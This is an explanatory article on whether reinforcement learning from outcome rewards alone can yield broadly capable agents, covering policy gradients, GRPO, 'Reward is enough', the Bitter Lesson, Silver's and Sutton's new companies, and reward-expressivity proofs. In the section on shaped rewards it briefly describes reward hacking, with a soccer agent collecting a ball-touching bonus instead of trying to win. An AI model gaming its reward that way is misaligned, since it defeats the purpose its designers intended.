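# Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards alone as a route to broadly capable agents

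## What it means to learn from outcomes alone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to raise a numerical score. The program can receive a score at every step, or a single score at the end that records only whether the attempt succeeded. Scoring the end result is useful because people can often recognise success without knowing how to achieve it. However, one number at the end of a long attempt gives very little information about what went right. Researchers disagree about how far such training can go, particularly whether it could produce agents capable across many domains and not just in one game or one kind of exam question.

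### One game of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The agent is the program that picks the moves. Its environment is everything else, including the board, the rules and the opponent. On each turn the agent receives an observation, which is the current position, and returns an action, which is a point to play on or a pass. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is a neural network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are written θ. One complete game is an episode, and the record of every position and move in it is a trajectory.

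The environment also issues a reward, a single number, after each action. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward used to train AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play (games against itself). The reward is 0 on every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The return is the total reward over the episode, so here it equals the final +1 or −1. A reward like this one, which depends only on the final result of an attempt, is called an outcome reward.

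If an agent makes a hundred moves in a game and learns only whether it won or lost, it gets at most one bit of information about all of them. It can't tell from that result alone which moves helped and which hurt. Working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem, and it causes most of the difficulty of learning from outcomes.

Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. Without a discount or a time limit, an agent that earns +1 for leaving a maze scores the same whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Outcome rewards also require attempts that end. Silver and colleagues hold that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

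### Four kinds of reward on one problem

One small mathematics problem is to add up the positive whole numbers below 100 that are multiples of 3 or 5. The multiples of 3 sum to 1,683 and the multiples of 5 to 950. The multiples of 15 appear in both lists and sum to 315, so the answer is 1,683 + 950 − 315 = 2,318.

An outcome reward depends only on the last line. It is 1 for 2,318 and 0 for anything else. A process reward scores the individual steps, so each correct subtotal earns something. A solution that gets all three subtotals right but slips in the final addition earns nothing under the outcome reward and most of the marks under the process reward. A lucky guess of 2,318 with no working earns full marks under the outcome reward. Murphy's book-length survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes process rewards as dense feedback and outcome rewards as sparse. Dense feedback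 requires someone or something to judge every step, and Murphy notes that a model that scores steps is typically harder to learn than one that scores results.

A shaped reward is a reward to which the designer has added hints. On the sum above, that might be a tenth of a point for each subtotal the solution writes down, right or wrong. Hints speed up learning when they point the right way, but an agent can also collect them for their own sake. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. This is a case of reward hacking: earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. (There is a safe form of hint. If Φ is any score for how promising a state looks, a bonus of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) adds up to a constant over the episode, so going back and forth gains nothing.)

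A verifiable reward is an outcome reward that a program computes by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running a set of software tests. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) contrasts such rewards, usually discrete marks for a correct final result, with the continuous scores of a learned model of answer quality. The word "verifiable" slightly overstates how reliable these checks are. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that a checker that works by matching patterns can fail to extract the answer or to match it correctly. For example, a poorly written checker might reject "2,318" because the stored answer has no comma.

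### How one number changes every move

In the simplest learning rule, the agent plays a game with its current policy. If it wins, the algorithm makes each move a little more probable in the position where the agent played it, and if it loses, a little less probable. The agent then plays another game with the updated policy.

The mathematics behind the rule is short, and the derivation here follows Murphy. Let τ be a trajectory with T actions and R(τ) its return. The quantity to maximise is the average return, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], over the trajectories that the policy generates. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each new state that follows. The gradient of J, the direction in which to move θ so that the average return rises fastest, involves the gradient of that product. Two facts simplify it. The gradient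 of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so they vanish. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k) \right]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes one action more probable, and the return multiplies every term equally. The method is so general because the terms for the environment's dynamics drop out, so the algorithm needs no equations for how the environment behaves, only the ability to act in it and observe a score. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, estimates the average of this weighted sum from sampled trajectories and takes a small step in that direction.

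For example, suppose that in some position the policy gives three moves probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and it plays the 10% move. Suppose also that the step size is 0.5 and that the network stores one adjustable preference per move, which is simpler than real networks. Whether the move was good or bad, a win raises its probability to about 18% and a loss lowers it to about 5%.

The same formula applies to language models, where the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) explains that when only the whole answer is rewarded, REINFORCE can use that one score for every token. In a correct solution to the sum above, the word "the" gets the same weight as the number 1,683.

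Learning from outcomes alone works, when it does, because of averaging. A blunder sometimes turns up in a won game, but it turns up more often in lost ones, so over many games the updates that discourage it outweigh those that encourage it. This can take a lot of games. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, the average return after that move rises from 0 to 0.04, while individual returns are all +1 or −1. It takes about 625 games for the noise in the average to shrink to the size of the effect, and several times that to see the effect clearly. Neural networks reduce this problem by sharing what they learn between similar positions, but they don't remove it, and it gets worse as attempts get longer.

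One standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, so that only better-than-expected results count in an action's favour. This reduces the noise and keeps the gradient correct on average. Another common remedy, crediting each action only with later rewards, doesn't help here because the whole reward comes after the last action. For language models, a popular baseline is the average reward across a group of attempts at the same problem, as in the algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

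If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Learning therefore depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the starting policy gives to successful attempts. With a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success.

### Pretraining and base models

Two players who move at random in Go still produce a winner, so a network trained "from scratch", meaning from random initialisation and with no human examples, gets some signal from its first game. But a language policy that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces any particular four-token answer only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Developers therefore start with pretraining, in which they train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text before using any reward. Murphy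 classes this as behaviour cloning, or learning by imitation. The resulting network is called a base model. If it has absorbed textbooks, worked solutions and program code, it already solves some problems some of the time, which gives outcome rewards some successes to reinforce.

### Generic algorithms and broadly capable agents

A generic algorithm learns different tasks with the same code and, as nearly as possible, the same settings. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for all three of AlphaZero's games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. But they trained a separate instance for each game, so each resulting player was a specialist. Strong evidence that one method learned three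 games is easily mistaken for evidence that one agent learned all three.

"Broadly capable" describes a single trained agent that is competent in many dissimilar domains. The term is a looser, graded version of "general intelligence", which Silver and colleagues define in *Reward is enough* as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts.

The easiest way to measure this is to run the agent on many tasks and report its scores. An average can mislead, since 95% on half the tasks and 5% on the rest gives the same average as 50% on all of them. If the agent trained on every task in the set, a high score shows capacity more than flexibility.

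Testing on unseen tasks is stricter. Improvement on tasks that training did not reward is called transfer, and it is stronger evidence the more those tasks differ from the training tasks. Testing an agent on a new maze from the same generator is a much weaker test than training it on mathematics and testing it on law. For models pretrained on a large share of the internet, it can be hard to establish that a task is unseen.

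The most demanding measure of an agent is its performance on real jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days. These jobs combine skills that tests usually separate, and they require high reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes completes a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. Long jobs are also expensive to run and hard to grade, so samples tend to be small.

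### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of reward and general ability tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

- The expressiveness claim: any goal can be written as a reward. This is the "reward hypothesis" of reinforcement learning, on which goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal.
- The from-scratch claim: maximising reward, starting from a randomly initialised network, yields general ability. The reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is the best-known statement in this neighbourhood.
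- The pretrained-start claim: outcome rewards yield general ability when the starting point is a model pretrained on human data.

The expressiveness claim is about what a reward can represent, and Murphy notes that its truth depends on the meaning of "goals and purposes". Even if it is entirely true, it implies nothing about whether an agent can learn from that reward. Given a proof checker, a reward of 1 for a correct proof of a hard theorem takes a few lines to write, but an agent that never finds a proof will learn nothing from it. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the reward hypothesis with their own, which is about the abilities that arise in pursuit of a goal.

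Most of the confusion is between the from-scratch claim and the pretrained-start claim, which are both about learning. If a language model becomes much better at mathematics through outcome rewards, that supports the pretrained-start claim. It is only weak evidence for the from-scratch claim, because the model began with a vast amount of human knowledge and the reward may only have improved how it uses that knowledge. Conversely, a failure to learn from scratch would not refute the pretrained-start claim. A fair test of the from-scratch claim requires a blank network and competence across many domains, while the pretrained-start claim requires a comparison with the base model, preferably on tasks outside the rewarded set.

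### Six places where human knowledge can enter

"Outcome rewards alone" describes the feedback an agent receives. The agent may still have learned with human help, since people can put knowledge into a system at six points even when the reward depends only on the outcome.

1. Network design. An architecture can match the structure of the task. Silver, Hubert and colleagues list, among the domain knowledge in AlphaZero, a network whose inputs and outputs follow the grid of the board.
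2. The rules or the simulator. A perfect simulator supplies cheap practice without limit, and a program that knows the rules can also look ahead by trying out moves before it commits to one.
3. The format of observations and actions. AlphaZero's chess network chose among 4,672 encoded moves, with the illegal ones masked out. An agent that had to move the pieces with a robot arm, from camera images, would face a far harder problem under the same reward.
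4. The choice and order of tasks. Someone decides which problems to train on, and whether easy ones come before hard ones. Self-play automates part of this, since the opponent improves along with the agent, but someone still chose the game.
5. The reward function. Deciding what counts as success takes knowledge, sometimes a lot of it. In the set-up of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, every question comes with a reference answer that an expert wrote.
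6. Initial training data. This covers human games, demonstrations and, above all, pretraining text.

The six vary in importance from system to system, and a system that lacks one can rely heavily on another. AlphaZero used no human games, but it had exact rules and a board that a computer can reset instantly. A language model that learns to solve mathematics problems may have no simulator and a very simple reward, but its initial data include much of what people have written about mathematics.

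## Arguments from nature and from the history of AI

The case for learning broad capabilities from scratch began with two analogies. Animals become competent at many things while pursuing a few simple needs, and AI researchers have repeatedly made more progress with general methods than with hand-written knowledge. Both analogies offer some support, but neither is quite about learning from outcome rewards alone.

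### From a squirrel to general intelligence

Silver and colleagues start from a squirrel that tries to stay fed. To do this it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. Nobody gives the squirrel separate goals for perception, memory and social intelligence. The argument in *Reward is enough* generalises from there:

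1. A rich environment poses many kinds of problem, so an agent needs many abilities to score highly in it.
2. Any behaviour that maximises a single simple reward in such an environment must therefore exhibit those abilities.
3. The choice of reward matters little, because very different rewards in the same world call for much the same abilities.
4. A sufficiently powerful agent that learns by trial and error to maximise its reward will acquire them.

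The third step is the surprising one, and the paper illustrates it with a deliberately trivial reward of +1 for each round pebble collected. A modest collector needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. A better one learns which beaches have them and how the tides move them. The best might quarry new pebbles, set up a pebble-collecting company or persuade people to help.

The first two steps are close to true by definition. If an environment demands planning, an agent that can't plan isn't maximising its reward there. The main empirical claim is the fourth step, which Silver and colleagues call a conjecture. An agent that is still learning has information only about the results of what it has tried, not about the best possible policy. A collector that earns 100 pebbles a day on the nearest beach might have to earn nothing for years while it builds a company, and its experience so far gives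 it no reason to start. This is another form of the coverage problem in language models.

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, attacked the argument in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) as "so vague as to be almost meaningless". On Roitblat's reading, Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and keep pointing out that known abilities are consistent with reward maximisation. That is a fair complaint about the first three steps, since one can tell such a story about almost any ability. Course slides from McGill University, where co-author Doina Precup teaches, present the paper more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether reward could be one overarching problem for AI. The fourth step does make a prediction, and the paper's main evidence for it is AlphaZero. Researchers had once treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, and AlphaZero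 learned all of them from wins and losses. However, Go is a small closed world. (*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response, disputes something else: whether a single number can represent several competing objectives.)

Silver and colleagues also concede that they offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent needs (its sample efficiency), and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

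The third concession, that learning from long streams of experience needs intermediate feedback, matters most here. The pebble collector gets a reward for each pebble, and a squirrel's hunger changes by the hour. Under a true outcome reward, the squirrel would learn how well it had eaten only at the end of its life. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that simple rewards are enough, which is a weaker claim than saying outcome rewards are.

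### The Bitter Lesson

The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough* and of the field's standard textbook. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and someone else eventually gets better results with a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computing. Available computation looks roughly constant over the few years of a typical project, so adding human knowledge seems the only way to improve a program, but computation grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

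Sutton expects two methods to keep improving with more computation: search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning. His essay draws on four fields. Only the last column below bears on reward, and the essay mostly leaves out the information in it.

| Field | What lost | What won | What the winner learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (1997) | Programs built on human understanding of chess | Massive search on special hardware | Very little, since people tuned its judgement of positions largely by hand |
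| Go | Expert knowledge that reduced the need for search | Search plus self-play | Results of games |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | Mostly recordings that people had transcribed |
| Computer vision | Hand-designed edges, shapes and features | Deep neural networks | Mostly images that people had labelled |

Of the four cases, only Go involved learning from outcomes. In speech and vision, the winning systems learned from human examples, and the essay credits "huge training sets" for progress in speech. It also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the knowledge that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The four cases are therefore decent evidence for general methods that use a lot of computation, but weak evidence for doing without human data.

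There is also a selection problem, because Sutton presents what he calls some of the most prominent examples, and all of them fit his lesson. A proper test would start from a list of AI problems and also count the cases that don't fit. Protein structure prediction would be hard to reconcile with the lesson, because AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in 2020, relied on a network with a lot of biological and geometric knowledge built in. A defender could reply that AlphaFold 3 dropped some of that machinery in 2024. But this reply exposes another weakness, which is that if the lesson holds only "in the long run", defenders can dismiss any present success of built-in knowledge as temporary.

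Later work gives the lesson some support. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. It also cites a comparison of reinforcement learning methods in which general techniques for stabilising neural network training beat improvements specific to reinforcement learning. The comparison is better evidence because it tested which methods work, rather than whether researchers follow the lesson.

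Pretraining on human text is the hard case for the bitter lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview whose hosts work for an investor in his new company, Sutton said that language models are both a positive and a negative example. He said they let developers use enormous amounts of computation, in line with the lesson, but depend on a finite stock of human writing that will eventually hold them back.

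Pretraining roughly fits the argument of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Nobody writes grammar or chemistry into a base model by hand, so the method is as general as Sutton could ask. But Sutton ends the essay by asking for agents that can discover as people can, instead of agents that contain what people have discovered, and a base model contains a great many of those discoveries. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether the limits of text still constrain a model once developers add rewards, and the history of chess and speech recognition can't settle that question.

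### The era of experience

In 2025 Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned these ideas into a programme. They divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems with precise rewards, but it did not make the jump to open-ended problems in the real world. In the era of human data, language models achieved the breadth that game-playing agents lacked. However, they gave up much of the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The coming era is supposed to combine the two, with agents that have four features:

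- Streams of experience. An agent keeps learning over months or years, where today's assistants mostly deal in short conversations and carry little from one to the next.
- Actions and observations grounded in the world. It operates computers, laboratory equipment or sensors as well as exchanging text with people.
- Grounded rewards. Its reward comes from measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, and not from an expert's opinion of the advice.
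- Planning and reasoning from experience. It learns to predict what its actions will do, and may come to think in ways that do not imitate human language.

A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert who judges only the recipe is predicting the result. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on such predictions limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

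Two of the features take the programme further from outcome rewards. A stream that runs for years has no natural end at which to score it, and signals such as heart rate or energy use arrive continuously. The paper also leaves more room for human data than its title suggests. It describes agents that learn "predominantly" from experience, and one of its main examples, AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This shows how far experience can extend a human start, but it doesn't show that the start was unnecessary.

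Silver and Sutton admit that an agent maximising one fixed signal doesn't look like something people could direct. They suggest a reward function that combines environmental signals according to the user's goal and adjusts to the user's feedback. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this leaves a serious alignment problem unsolved.)

### Three positions on what reward needs

The first position is that agents should learn from their own experience rather than from human data. Silver and colleagues argue that a fixed data set is enough only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, records of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's further claim that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because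 it can't evaluate its own output. One reply is that an outcome reward supplies the missing evaluation. A proof checker, for instance, tests whether a proof is valid, whether or not it resembles earlier ones. Sutton's objection therefore applies much more to pretraining alone than to pretraining followed by rewards.

The position is softer in conversation, where neither Sutton nor Khurram Javed, his former student and now business partner, insisted on a blank network. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that it and learning should work together, though in practice their supporters have been enemies. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, but he complained that the models stop learning once people start to use them.

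The second position, which underlies current practice at the leading AI companies, is to pretrain on human data and then scale up the rewards. Its supporters tend to present it as a recipe that works, with less theory behind it. The closest thing to a slogan comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which wrote that developers need not teach a model how to solve a problem, because with the right incentives it develops problem-solving strategies itself. Silver and Sutton quote this passage with approval, but the model had already been pretrained, so both camps can cite the result as support. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, lists scaling models and data as one pathway to superintelligence and technological paradigm shifts as another. On that view, the present recipe could keep working even if a different one overtakes it.

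The third position is that agents need built-in structure, other learning signals or both in addition to reward. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict observations is the bulk and reinforcement learning the cherry. His reason is that prediction provides far more information to learn from, since a second of video contains millions of numbers to predict, whereas an outcome reward gives at most one bit for an entire attempt. In 2022 LeCun proposed an architecture in which an agent learns a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond, and uses it to plan with little trial and error.

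Silver and colleagues reply that a reward-maximising agent may use any other signal in its experience, including prediction of what it will observe next, if doing so helps it earn more reward. This removes much of the disagreement about mechanism, but it leaves open how much the agent learns from prediction and how much from reward. If an agent learns nearly everything by prediction and uses reward only to choose among actions, "reward is enough" is true in a rather weak sense.

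In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome, and that much of what looks like learning is inborn. Silver and colleagues can accept some of this, given the example of the gazelle, but they expect learned knowledge to matter more in richer environments and longer lives. They also write that artificial agents would get their innate knowledge "by design". This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's essay, which argues that designers should stop building their own knowledge into agents. One way to resolve this is to let an outer learning process find the innate knowledge, as evolution did.

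### How good is the analogy with animals?

Evolution seems at first to be the best evidence for the from-scratch claim. Reproductive success is close to an outcome reward, and selection for it produced human intelligence without a teacher or text. Silver and colleagues describe natural selection as maximising fitness through mutation and recombination across a population.

Evolution shows that a search from a blank start can produce general intelligence, but that search took billions of years and an astronomical number of lives. Its success is almost no evidence about whether people could gather the resources to repeat it. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that evolved intelligence could ask the question.

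Learning within one lifetime requires far fewer resources than evolution, but it doesn't start from nothing. In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied the following month with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run soon after birth. No animal could learn to control its legs that quickly by trial and error from random muscle movements. Evolution has already provided much of this ability, and Karpathy suggested that pretraining on internet text is a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

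Sutton gave a partial answer in comments to Sequoia Capital. Nobody shows an animal which muscles to twitch, so it can't acquire its basic skills by copying correct answers. Even a child who hears the word "Paris" has to work out the movements that produce the sound. Javed added that copying another person's exact movements would produce the wrong sound, because the child's mouth is different. This is a good argument against imitation as the main way animals learn, but it doesn't address the zebra, whose head start came from its genes.

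The size of that head start is easier to estimate than its importance. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes at most. A brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections among nearly 10¹¹ neurons. Listing where each connection goes would take about 37 bits per connection, or roughly 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. So evolution must have passed on compact rules for growing and training a mind, not a finished one. Zador thinks this bottleneck may favour rules that generalise. Pretraining, by contrast, fills a network with specific facts and skills. The genome's small capacity supports Sutton's view to some extent, because it suggests the inborn part of intelligence might be small enough to find. But evolution needed a vast amount of trial and error to find it.

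Animals also differ from outcome-trained agents in the rewards they get. If reproductive success is the outcome, then hunger, pain, fear and curiosity are closer to shaped rewards, and they evolved because they usually led to surviving offspring. Reproductive success itself comes too late for an animal to learn from it and use what it learned. Silver and colleagues similarly suggest that an inborn reward signal guides learning during life in a way that serves fitness.

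Dopamine shows how a brain might stretch sparse rewards further. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal a reward prediction error, much like the one in temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the animal's estimate of future reward before the latest event, V(s′) is the estimate after it, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Unexpected juice gives an error of +1. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the light gives an error of +1, because it raises the estimate of future reward, and the juice gives 0. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1. Recordings from dopamine neurons broadly followed this pattern.

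An agent with good value estimates can get feedback long before the final result, as a chess player can tell that a move was a blunder well before checkmate. Silver and colleagues make this point in response to the concern that a reward signal provides too little information to learn from. But an agent that never reaches a reward has no basis for predicting one. Dopamine is evidence that brains use something like reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much of an animal's ability comes from that learning.

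Human intelligence complicates the argument from squirrels. One of the Sequoia interviewers pointed out that people who want to prove theorems go to school, which Sutton had already dismissed as a recent invention that isn't essential to intelligence. The reply was that proofs and chess only look like the height of intelligence and are fairly easy for computers, while moving and seeing are hard. Sutton did grant that language and culture give people big advantages. For theorem-proving the objection still seems strong, because mathematicians build on knowledge from thousands of predecessors. Silver and Sutton can answer that other people are part of an agent's environment, so learning from them counts as experience, just as a dog learns from experience that includes its owner. But then an agent that reads a library during its life is also learning from experience, which makes the first two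 positions harder to distinguish. They differ mainly in whether the agent chooses what to read and can test it by acting.

### Two companies that bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major investment). Its stated aim is superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer of "superlearners". Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, describes it as pursuing a self-learning AI.

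Six people joined Ineffable in September 2026 with the title of cofounder, though none of them founded the company (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*). Four came from Google DeepMind. Three of those, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Their background is slightly awkward for a company that wants to avoid human data, because AlphaStar's training began with records of human games. News about Ineffable has so far concerned money, staff and hardware, and it seems to have published no experiments.

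Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* (2026), the lab's goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Nichols (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*, reports that those two firms and Amplify Partners led a funding round of undisclosed size. Flying Fish Ventures, which also took part, was an early investor in Ineffable, and one of Ineffable's new cofounders came from the firm. So some of the most detailed public statements of the first position come from people with a financial interest in it, or from interviews that their investors host. The Sequoia interviewers pushed back several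 times, but these interests are still a reason to discount the framing.

Javed and Sutton justify their approach with the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be approximate, and it must keep learning about whichever part of the world it is in. They conclude that synthetic data and hand-built simulators are poor substitutes for experience, because human experts have to decide what goes into them. When an interviewer objected that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that this takes teams of engineers to build the simulator and correct its errors. The hypothesis also weakens one of the standard arguments for the first position, which is based on success at Go. A computer can simulate Go exactly, so success there is little evidence of success in a world too complex to simulate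 that way.

Oak Lab has published a first piece of research, on a narrower problem. When a network makes an error, ordinary training methods spread the blame across all its parameters, including those attached to inputs that are pure noise. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD gives each weight its own step size. In a simple linear predictor, weight i changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha_i \, \delta \, x_i$$

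where x_i is the input, δ is now the error in the prediction and α_i is the step size. If successive corrections to a weight point the same way, α_i grows. If they keep cancelling, as they do for noise, it shrinks. Oak Lab's new version, NetworkIDBD, extends the idea to neural networks, and The Next Web reports that it found the real pattern in tests where standard training absorbed the noise. The work continues a line that Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, had already pursued. It could make learning from a continuous stream much more efficient, but it is a result about prediction. It doesn't test whether an agent becomes broadly capable by maximising reward.

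*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes the larger plan. Every component of the agent learns continually, and every weight has its own learned step size. The agent also sets its own intermediate goals. It constructs a feature of its experience, makes reaching that feature a subtask, learns a behaviour that reaches it, learns to predict the results of that behaviour, and uses the predictions to plan. If this worked, the agent would generate much of the intermediate feedback that an outcome reward lacks. But the plan depends on deep networks that can keep learning without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new learning. Sutton considers that problem "totally curable", but Oak Lab has yet to show a complete agent of this kind.

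## Mathematical results on reward and on learning from it

Proofs can settle parts of this dispute, though usually for environments much simpler than the real world. Results on what a reward can express mostly favor outcome rewards, but results on how fast an agent can learn from such rewards are more mixed and depend heavily on where the agent starts.

### What a reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis equates having a goal with maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If it is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a complete solution to reinforcement learning would also solve AI. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

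They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of an agent's observations and actions. The ranking also covers gambles, such as a coin flip between two histories. A reward that reproduces the ranking exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness. For any two gambles, one ranks above the other or they tie. "No opinion" is not an option.
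- Transitivity. If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence. If A beats B, then a coin flip between A and C beats the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the event.

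Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are the standard axioms of rational choice, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u whose average ranks the gambles correctly. Temporal γ-indifference then lets u break down into one reward per event:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here t is the opening event, h is everything after it, and r(t) depends on t alone.

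A ranking that fails only temporal γ-indifference still has a reward of sorts, namely the change in u each time the history gets longer. But computing it can require a memory of the whole history. This matters less for outcome rewards than for step rewards. If attempts end, a grader can read the complete record and pay out u once, so an outcome reward of this kind needs only the axioms of rational choice. (The policy may still need a good memory to earn it.)

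Most reinforcement learning instead uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some simple tasks have no such reward. Suppose a car drives endlessly around a loop made of two stretches of road. On each stretch it can keep to the left (action a) or to the right (action b). Its owner accepts "a on both" and "b on both" but not a change of sides. Let f be the discounted total reward from the choice on stretch 1 and g the same for stretch 2, so that a policy's return is one f plus one g. If both acceptable policies are optimal, they have the same return M, and

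$$[f(a)+g(b)] + [f(b)+g(a)] = [f(a)+g(a)] + [f(b)+g(b)] = 2M$$

The brackets on the left are the returns of the two mixed policies. Neither can exceed M, because M is the best possible return, and they add up to 2M, so both equal M. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too. Even without requiring optimality, no reward can make both acceptable policies score higher than both mixed ones, because "a on both" beats "a then b" only if g(a) is larger than g(b), while "b on both" beats "b then a" only if g(b) is larger than g(a).

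Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this example, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that works in all of them.

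Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the task's violation of temporal γ-indifference. The standard fix is to include history in the state. If the car's state includes the side it used on the previous stretch, a reward of 1 for using the same side again solves the problem. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a designer has to decide which parts of the history to include. An outcome reward mostly avoids this, since a grader can check at the end of a drive whether the car ever changed sides.

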